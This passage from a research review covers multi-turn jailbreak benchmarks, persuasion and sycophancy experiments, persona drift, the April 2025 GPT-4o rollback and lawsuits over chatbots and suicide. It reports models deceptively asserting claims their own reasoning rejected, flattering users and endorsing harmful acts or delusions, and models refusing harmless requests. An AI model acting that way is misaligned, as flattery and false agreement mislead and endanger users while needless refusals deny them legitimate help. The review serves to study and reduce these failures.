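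These explanations have different implications for cooperative design. If extra attempts are the whole cause, conversation length should affect the safety of curt and warm models equally. If concessions are the cause, a model trained to accept what users say and build on it would be especially vulnerable in long conversations.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 5% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is

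1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599 ≈ 40%.

If each request had a 5% chance of producing a harmful output, regardless of the earlier turns, a one-turn test would give a success rate of 5% and a ten-turn test would give about 40%, even though the conversation had no effect on the model. A fair comparison would send the single-turn request ten times, each in a new conversation, and count any success.

Researchers need to run those extra attempts because the formula usually overstates the result. If half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5%, but only about 33% of requests succeed within ten attempts. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated whole multi-turn conversations up to ten times. On one older collection, GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful replies to 1.9% of conversations on a single attempt and to 4.4% within ten attempts. If the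 attempts had been independent, the ten-attempt figure would have been 17.5%.

Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted published comparisons of attack methods. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave five multi-turn methods the same number of turns and retries in *MT-JailBench*, some lost much of their advantage. But chance may not explain all the failures. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), one of the few papers to address this directly, attributes its high failure rates, such as 89.0% for Llama 3 8B, to the state of the conversation and not to random variation between samples.

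### What the multi-turn safety benchmarks show

*MultiBreak* contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. On a single try, attack success rates across five models ranged from 67.7% to 83.3% according to one automated judge, and from 26.6% to 80.4% according to another. The two judges' results differed most for a small DeepSeek model. Human reviewers agreed with the first judge on 77% of that model's replies and with the second on only 13%, but the first judge flagged as harmful 60% of the replies that the reviewers considered harmless.

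Song and colleagues also report that success rose by up to 44.8 percentage points from single-turn prompts to six-turn conversations in the same category. For this comparison, they chose the five categories with the lowest single-turn success. This made a rise likely, because very low scores are often partly due to chance and have more room to go up than down. While building the collection, they had also kept conversations that worked against other models, and the single-turn prompts came from a different method. The 44.8-point rise is therefore weak evidence of how much risk the extra turns add.

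In *TAF-MED*, the test with users who plan to treat themselves medically, the share of unsafe replies rose sharply at the second turn, then fell to 53.1% at the third. The counts imply that 70% to 75% of conversations with an unsafe second reply also had an unsafe third one, compared with at most 24% of the others. The concession hypothesis predicts this pattern. But some models are weaker than others, and some medical questions are harder to handle safely, so the same conversations could fail twice without the first failure causing the second.

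Some conversations recovered after a failure, with 495 of the 2,521 that had an unsafe second reply returning to a safe one at the third. Among conversations that began safely, 53.7% became unsafe at the second turn, and about 17% of those still safe did so at the third. In *CompanionSafe*, eight of the ten companion chatbots had a higher unsafe rate at each longer conversation length, but failures also tended to come early. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, about 40% first did so at turn two or three, 28% at turn four or five, and 16% at turn six or seven. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 after one more turn and to 5.5 after another.

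Part of this early concentration may arise because the most vulnerable conversations drop out first. The first follow-up may also be a harder test than the opening message, because users often start to push there.

Single-turn tests give a rough idea of which models will stay safe over multiple turns. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the rank correlation between models' single-turn and multi-turn scores was 0.73, but one model fell from third place to eighth. In *TAF-MED*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its initially safe conversations later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

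Some failures seem to happen because models lose track of the user's stated aim, rather than because they go along with it. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations about images, includes cases where a model refused an openly unsafe request and then answered related questions as though they had nothing to do with it. Better use of the common ground would have made these models more careful, so these cases support the idea that models miss intent spread across messages. However, they are selected examples and do not show how often this happens.

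### Current models under sustained disagreement

The newest results on commercial models come from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models come to agree with a mistaken user. A language model played the user, never conceding and making a new argument every turn. *SPINE* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in conversations of up to 25 turns. For each model, 100 conversations began with a question containing a false factual premise, and another 100 with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. A conversation ended in "collapse" if the model asserted the user's premise as a general truth.

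The reported collapse rates are cumulative, so they cannot fall as conversations get longer. The last four columns of the table therefore show the hazard, which is the risk of collapse in each stretch among conversations still intact at its start.

| Model and premise | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Risk in turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
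| Gemini 3.1 Pro, false fact | 51% | 97% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, false fact | 50% | 92% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, false fact | 42% | 74% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, false fact | 25% | 65% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotype | 41% | 62% | 22% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, stereotype | 30% | 55% | 23% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stereotype | 9% | 21% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
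| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotype | 0% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 2% |

Short tests miss many failures. GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns but did so in a fifth of conversations within 25. Gemini also became much more likely to accept a false fact after the fifth turn. But in every row the risk was lower after turn ten than in turns 6–10, so there is no sign that models generally become easier to lead as a conversation goes on. As in the medical test, the weakest conversations drop out, which could hide a rise in risk among the others. Some of the later percentages are also based on very few conversations, and Gemini had only seven left by turn 11.

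Tang and colleagues found that the model's reasoning, where they could read it, still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek told the user that traffic lights detect cars by weight, after reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. This is consistent with the idea that a model can recognize a problem and still give way to the user. However, the experiment covered facts and stereotypes, and endorsing a stereotype is different from helping with a harmful request.

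A simulated user who answered the model's last reply caused substantially more collapses than prewritten scripts did. Such a user is more realistic than a script, but few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 turns.

Ordinary disagreement over a few turns may have much weaker effects. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested five models on medical questions. Four were sycophantic more often in multi-turn exchanges than in single-turn ones, but the multi-turn rate was only about 7%. The fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

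### Persuasion over three turns and a training remedy

An earlier experiment suggests that much of the damage can come from the user's first attempt to change the model's answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called DuET-PD, based on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and safety. A simulated user spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model had first answered correctly, or for the right answer if it had not. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again but left this check out of the conversation so that it would not influence later replies.

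Across nine models, misleading arguments reversed an average of 79.3% of correct knowledge answers and 52.2% of correct safety answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3% on knowledge, but only from 85.2% to 74.6% on safety. The first turn usually had the largest effect. The medical and companion tests showed the same pattern, and the same explanation may apply here.

Simply repeating the wrong answer reversed 76.0% of correct answers from the seven open models, slightly more than arguments from evidence did (74.0%). On the two closed models, evidence worked better, reversing 40.9% of correct answers compared with 32.2% for repetition. Emotional appeals were among the least effective in both groups. In *SPINE*, by contrast, emotional appeals had the strongest association with weakening, which followed 44.3% of them. The two experiments differ in their models, questions and definitions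 of success, so it is not clear whether newer models are more sensitive to emotion.

Tan and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more resistant. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They trained one version only to resist misleading arguments, and another, which they call Holistic DPO, to accept valid corrections as well. For comparison, they gave the original model a system prompt instructing it to be cautious and critical.

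| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety accuracy after misleading arguments | Valid safety corrections accepted | Knowledge accuracy after misleading arguments | Valid knowledge corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% | 71.7% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 13.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% | 98.6% |
| Trained to resist | 89.4% | 1.2% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
| Balanced training | 76.5% | 70.3% | 9.9% | 89.4% |

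Training only for resistance produced a model that almost never changed its answers about safety, whether or not those answers were correct. Balanced training avoided this but made the model modestly less resistant. Part of the improvement from balanced training was in the model's answers before any persuasion, where safety accuracy rose from 72.0% to 89.0%. Balanced training worked far less well on knowledge questions, where misleading arguments still reversed 73.5% of correct answers.

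The remedy shows that yielding over several turns comes at least partly from training, and that developers can reduce it without making a model stubborn. The remedy is weaker evidence about harmful compliance, because picking the unsafe option in a multiple-choice question is closer to agreeing with a false belief than to writing instructions for a crime, and because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kinds of argument.

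### Long histories and stored profiles

A conversation can also affect a model when the user isn't arguing with it. Researchers at MIT and Penn State had 38 students use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions over two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models, along with ten personal dilemmas adapted from forum posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the forum's readers. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

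In a separate condition, the models received a short profile based on the student's history, similar to the memory feature in many chatbots. The table gives the results from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, with increases shown as regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with stored profile |
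|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The stored profile had the largest effect overall, although it was much shorter than the history it summarized. One reason may be that the profile, unlike the full history, came with an instruction to personalize the reply. The models may have been responding more to that instruction than to the information about the student.

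Unrelated text sometimes had an effect too. When the researchers replaced the students' histories with synthetic conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Shomik Jain, who led the study, suggests in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that length may sometimes matter more than content. The Llama result is less reliable, because long contexts made that model produce gibberish so often that the researchers excluded 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones.

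In a larger experiment across 14 models, by contrast, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated science, maths and coding conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 percentage points. Conversation that revealed a user's personality and circumstances raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when that user was not the one asking the question. Length alone does not reliably make models more agreeable, and personal content seems to matter more. These conversations came from synthetic characters, while the MIT and Penn State histories came from real people, so neither experiment is clearly the better guide.

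The profile also had less influence when it was farther from the question. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points when it came directly before the question, but by only 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated them. This fits the idea that instructions at the top lose influence in a long context. Here the loss made the model less sycophantic, so whether it is dangerous depends on how the early text affects the model's behavior.

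Neither experiment tests the concession hypothesis directly. In both, the models answered a single new question after a conversation history that someone else had written, so they had not themselves accepted smaller versions of the same request.

### Drift away from the assistant

Shanahan and colleagues argued that a conversation can gradually change which character a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this change inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its internal states. They then subtracted the average state for these roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how closely its current state resembles the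 assistant's.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations about a user's emotional problems and in discussions of the nature of AI. They drifted most when users revealed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded that it describe its experiences, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Practical questions and clearly defined tasks kept the models close to the assistant persona.

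A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. The drift was therefore not simply cumulative. If each concession had pushed the model further from the assistant persona and left it there, its earlier position should have mattered more. In one conversation that began with a persona jailbreak, ordinary requests for explanations brought Qwen back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. Earlier replies can still have an indirect effect, however, because the user's messages depend on what the model has said.

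To test whether drift was linked to harm, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question on the second turn. They paired each of 2,750 combinations of role and opening question with 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the assistant on the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful reply on the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the assistant therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often replies were harmful. The role also mattered. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but those playing the demon gave more harmful replies, much as the models trained to play villains did.

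The researchers also tried to hold the models in place with a method called activation capping:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the internal state, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the model is above τ, nothing changes. If it falls below, the method moves it back to τ. They set τ near the assistant's typical position. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

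Capping also helped in longer conversations, although the evidence comes from a few case studies. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed they were awakening an AI, and told the user they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged and Llama identified the signs of serious distress.

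These results complicate the claim that warmth makes models easier to lead into harmful outputs. The extremely sycophantic replies in the case studies appeared as the models moved away from the assistant character. Versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pretrained described themselves more often with words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" when steered towards that character. An agreeable character may therefore help keep a model safe, while emotional conversations draw it into another role, such as a devoted companion. The three models are relatively old and do not write out their reasoning, so current commercial models may behave differently.

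### Cooperativeness and length together

None of these studies varies both a model's cooperativeness and the number of turns in the same experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models to be supportive and also tested long conversations, but they tested the supportive models only on single questions and ran the long conversations only with models they had not trained. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested their warm models on single messages.

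*SPINE* is a partial substitute because it includes three versions of Olmo 3 7B with different training. After 25 turns, the version trained to follow instructions had endorsed 44% of the stereotypes, and the version trained to reason 62%. The pretrained version had endorsed only 8%, but mainly because it gave repetitive replies that did not engage with the user. These versions differ in far more than cooperativeness, and each was given only the ten most recent turns.

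The missing experiment would train copies of one model on the same conversations with warm, neutral and cold replies. Each copy would then receive the same harmful request at the start of a conversation, after several turns in which it had accepted related premises, and after equally many turns about something else. It would also receive the request alone as many times as the longest conversation gave it chances to fail. The result of interest is

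(warm after concessions − warm at the start) − (neutral after concessions − neutral at the start),

where each term is a rate of harmful compliance. A clearly positive value would mean that warmth makes a model easier to lead. If the value were close to zero, with both models failing more often after concessions, the danger would lie in the conversation and not in the warmth.

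## Evidence from deployed chatbots and their users

Researchers can't control a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people as tightly as a model in an experiment. But deployed products show whether the pressure to please people causes sycophancy in practice, and how people respond to it. The evidence is much better for sycophancy than for harmful compliance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

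OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

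In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. The update also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

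A simplified example shows how this can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. Suppose training scores each reply as

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user feedback,

where w is the weight given to feedback. A reply that corrects the user gets a main score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.5, while one that agrees gets 0.6 and 0.9. The correction wins as long as w is below one third. Above that, agreement wins, although the scores themselves have not changed. These numbers are invented, and the real training used more signals.

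OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model could pass them and still encourage someone's reckless plan.

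The update almost certainly caused the behaviour, which appeared with it and stopped when OpenAI rolled it back. It is much less clear which change in the update was responsible. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account gives refusal rates for the two versions, so the episode does not show whether the more sycophantic version was also more willing to help with a crime.

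OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to try some updates with volunteers first. It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities. The choice would help people who dislike flattery, but others might choose a more flattering personality.

### How often models take the user's side

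The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but models that nobody withdrew also side with users more often than people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. They measured how often a model endorsed something the user had done or planned to do:

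endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action ÷ replies that explicitly affirm or reject it.

On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. Models did so "49% more often" according to the abstract, and 48% more often according to the detailed results. These figures seem to be percentage points, because each model's label in the chart is its difference from the human rate. If so, models endorsed the action about 87% of the time on average. With a relative increase of 48%, the average would be only about 58%.

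The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one post whose writer had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted answer on Reddit said visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the writer they had done nothing wrong and praised their intention to clean up.

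The third set is closest to harmful compliance. It contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work. Among replies that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected the action, models endorsed it 47% of the time on average. For the median model, only 1,432 replies, about 22%, were that clear, so clear endorsements may have made up only around a tenth of all replies. Approving of a forgery is also different from giving someone the means to carry it out, although some replies may have done both.

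### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones.

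| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still substantial for a single conversation. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

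In the first experiment, how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their actions. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. This fits the distinction between a friendly manner and accepting what the user says. It also suggests that making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would do little to protect its users. Because the researchers controlled the content of the replies, the experiment does not show whether training a model to be warm makes it endorse users' actions more.

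The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, because participants often took attempts at a neutral reply as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The ratings also measure what people intended to do just after reading a reply or finishing a chat, and those intentions may not last.

### The commercial incentive

Participants preferred the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologise. They rated these replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called the model "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

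A company that trains its model on user ratings, or judges an update by how often people return, could therefore unintentionally make the model more sycophantic. The GPT-4o update is an example, since the users who tested it seemed to like it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require companies to test for sycophancy before release.

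The incentive has limits, however. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and a reputation for flattery can put people off a product they use for serious work. People who say they would use a model again may not keep using it for months. Companies can also collect feedback that rewards flattery less, as Community Alignment's preference data show.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Several families blame chatbots for a relative's death. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

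The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. Sycophancy is hard to classify under the judge's distinction because it is arguably a feature of the design but appears only in what the chatbot writes.

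No court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death or whether the companies were at fault. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit, and the court dismissed it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement in principle that covered several families.

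The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, filed the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a filing covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

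Neither point rules out that the chatbot contributed to harm, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still validate someone's despair a few messages later, and a person already at risk can still be harmed. But the parents' complaint is also one side's account of a long record.

In February 2026, a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, including claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, describes the shared issue in its *Case Update* as whether GPT-4o was a defective product. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as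 Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

On 1 December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from strict product liability. A separate federal case over a murder-suicide is also going ahead after a judge refused to pause it for a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

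A recent case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, introduced dark ideas unprompted and failed to end the conversation when he raised suicide. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the account is accurate, it resembles the drift into another character that Lu and colleagues found in emotional conversations. But if ChatGPT introduced the dark ideas itself, it would be doing something different from agreeing with a user.

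State governments have made broader allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also allege that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent, citing sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence.

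### Why a single case cannot isolate agreeableness

Even a complete chat history would not show that an agreeable design caused a death. The same conversation may also have involved stored memories, hundreds of earlier messages and safeguards that failed to recognise a crisis. A case report describes only one combination of these factors, so it cannot isolate the effect of the design.

The coordinated cases also involve different kinds of failure, including false agreement, such as reinforcing a delusion, and harmful compliance, such as telling someone how to harm themselves. A blunt, unfriendly model with weak safeguards could give such instructions without being sycophantic. Lawsuits are also a highly selected sample because they leave out people who were helped or unaffected by similar conversations.

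A controlled audit can separate some of these causes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each 20 turns long. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic, escalated less and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI's choices therefore seem to matter, although the two models differ in much more than agreeableness.

The same models also behaved very differently in the chat interface and through the API, the direct connection that developers and most researchers use, so a laboratory test may not reproduce what a user experienced. Conversations with almost the same overall level of a behaviour could develop quite differently from turn to turn, so an average can fail to show when a conversation went wrong.

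Researchers could investigate a case better by replaying the user's messages to several versions of the same model, changing only its agreeableness, memory or safeguards. Running each version many times would show how much of the difference between versions was due to chance. The test would still be imperfect, because a real user would have responded differently to different replies.

### How developers combine warmth with limits

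Developers now describe warmth and firmness as parts of the same good response. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and the company wants ChatGPT to be supportive and respectful of different values. Anthropic says that Claude should respond to someone with suicidal thoughts with care and compassion, while pointing them towards helplines, professionals or people they trust. In improvisers' terms, the model accepts that the person is in pain but does not accept the conclusion they draw from it.

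To achieve this, Anthropic uses training and product features, including the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. In October 2025, OpenAI published a GPT-5 update's results on new tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Such tests address a gap that the GPT-4o episode exposed, because a user can become dependent without making a request that a model should refuse.

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's safety tests, show uneven progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled harmful requests about as well as earlier models and rarely refused harmless ones. But their responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Anthropic says it largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai.

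Single-turn and multi-turn results did not always agree. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, although its replies were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm. A longer reply may seem more helpful but give a vulnerable user more information than is safe.

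Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both handled harmful requests better when the system prompt included safety instructions. Adding such instructions is therefore a quick and useful remedy, as it was for GPT-4o. But a companion app built through the API does not automatically include them, so the same model could be less safe there than on claude.ai.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports in its overview of results that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The improvement extended to cases where the danger lay in the context rather than in an explicit request. A model that accepts a user's story might be expected to fail in such cases. Developers can evidently reduce unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals at the same time, though the comparison does not show whether a change in warmth contributed.

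These results mostly compare each model with its predecessors and do not compare warm and neutral versions of the same model. A model can also perform as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations and still fail too often.

### When agreement is appropriate

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be good advice. Mike Caulfield, who writes about digital literacy, argues that not all sycophancy is harmful. Cheng and colleagues also accept that endorsing a user's action is not always harmful when the request is for general advice. For example, if someone asks whether it was all right to leave a party early because they were exhausted, the right answer is probably yes.

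Cheng and colleagues give an example of sycophancy in which a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". This would be a poor response to someone who had lied to a friend, but a kind and accurate one to someone who felt guilty for leaving a violent partner. A model often has only the user's account to go on, and asking what happened is frequently better than either reassuring the user or agreeing that they did wrong.

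Coldness and excessive caution can also harm users. A distressed person who gets a curt refusal may stop talking before the chatbot can direct them to help. Safety training can make a model too cautious, as when Le and colleagues' Llama 3 refused nearly every harmless request that looked harmful. Someone asking how to talk to a suicidal friend needs an answer, even though the subject is dangerous.

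This problem is worse because dangerous conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a strict safeguard that interrupts 99% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the others would interrupt about 50 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it caught. That might be acceptable if the interruption were a gentle question about how the user is feeling, but much less so if it ended the conversation.
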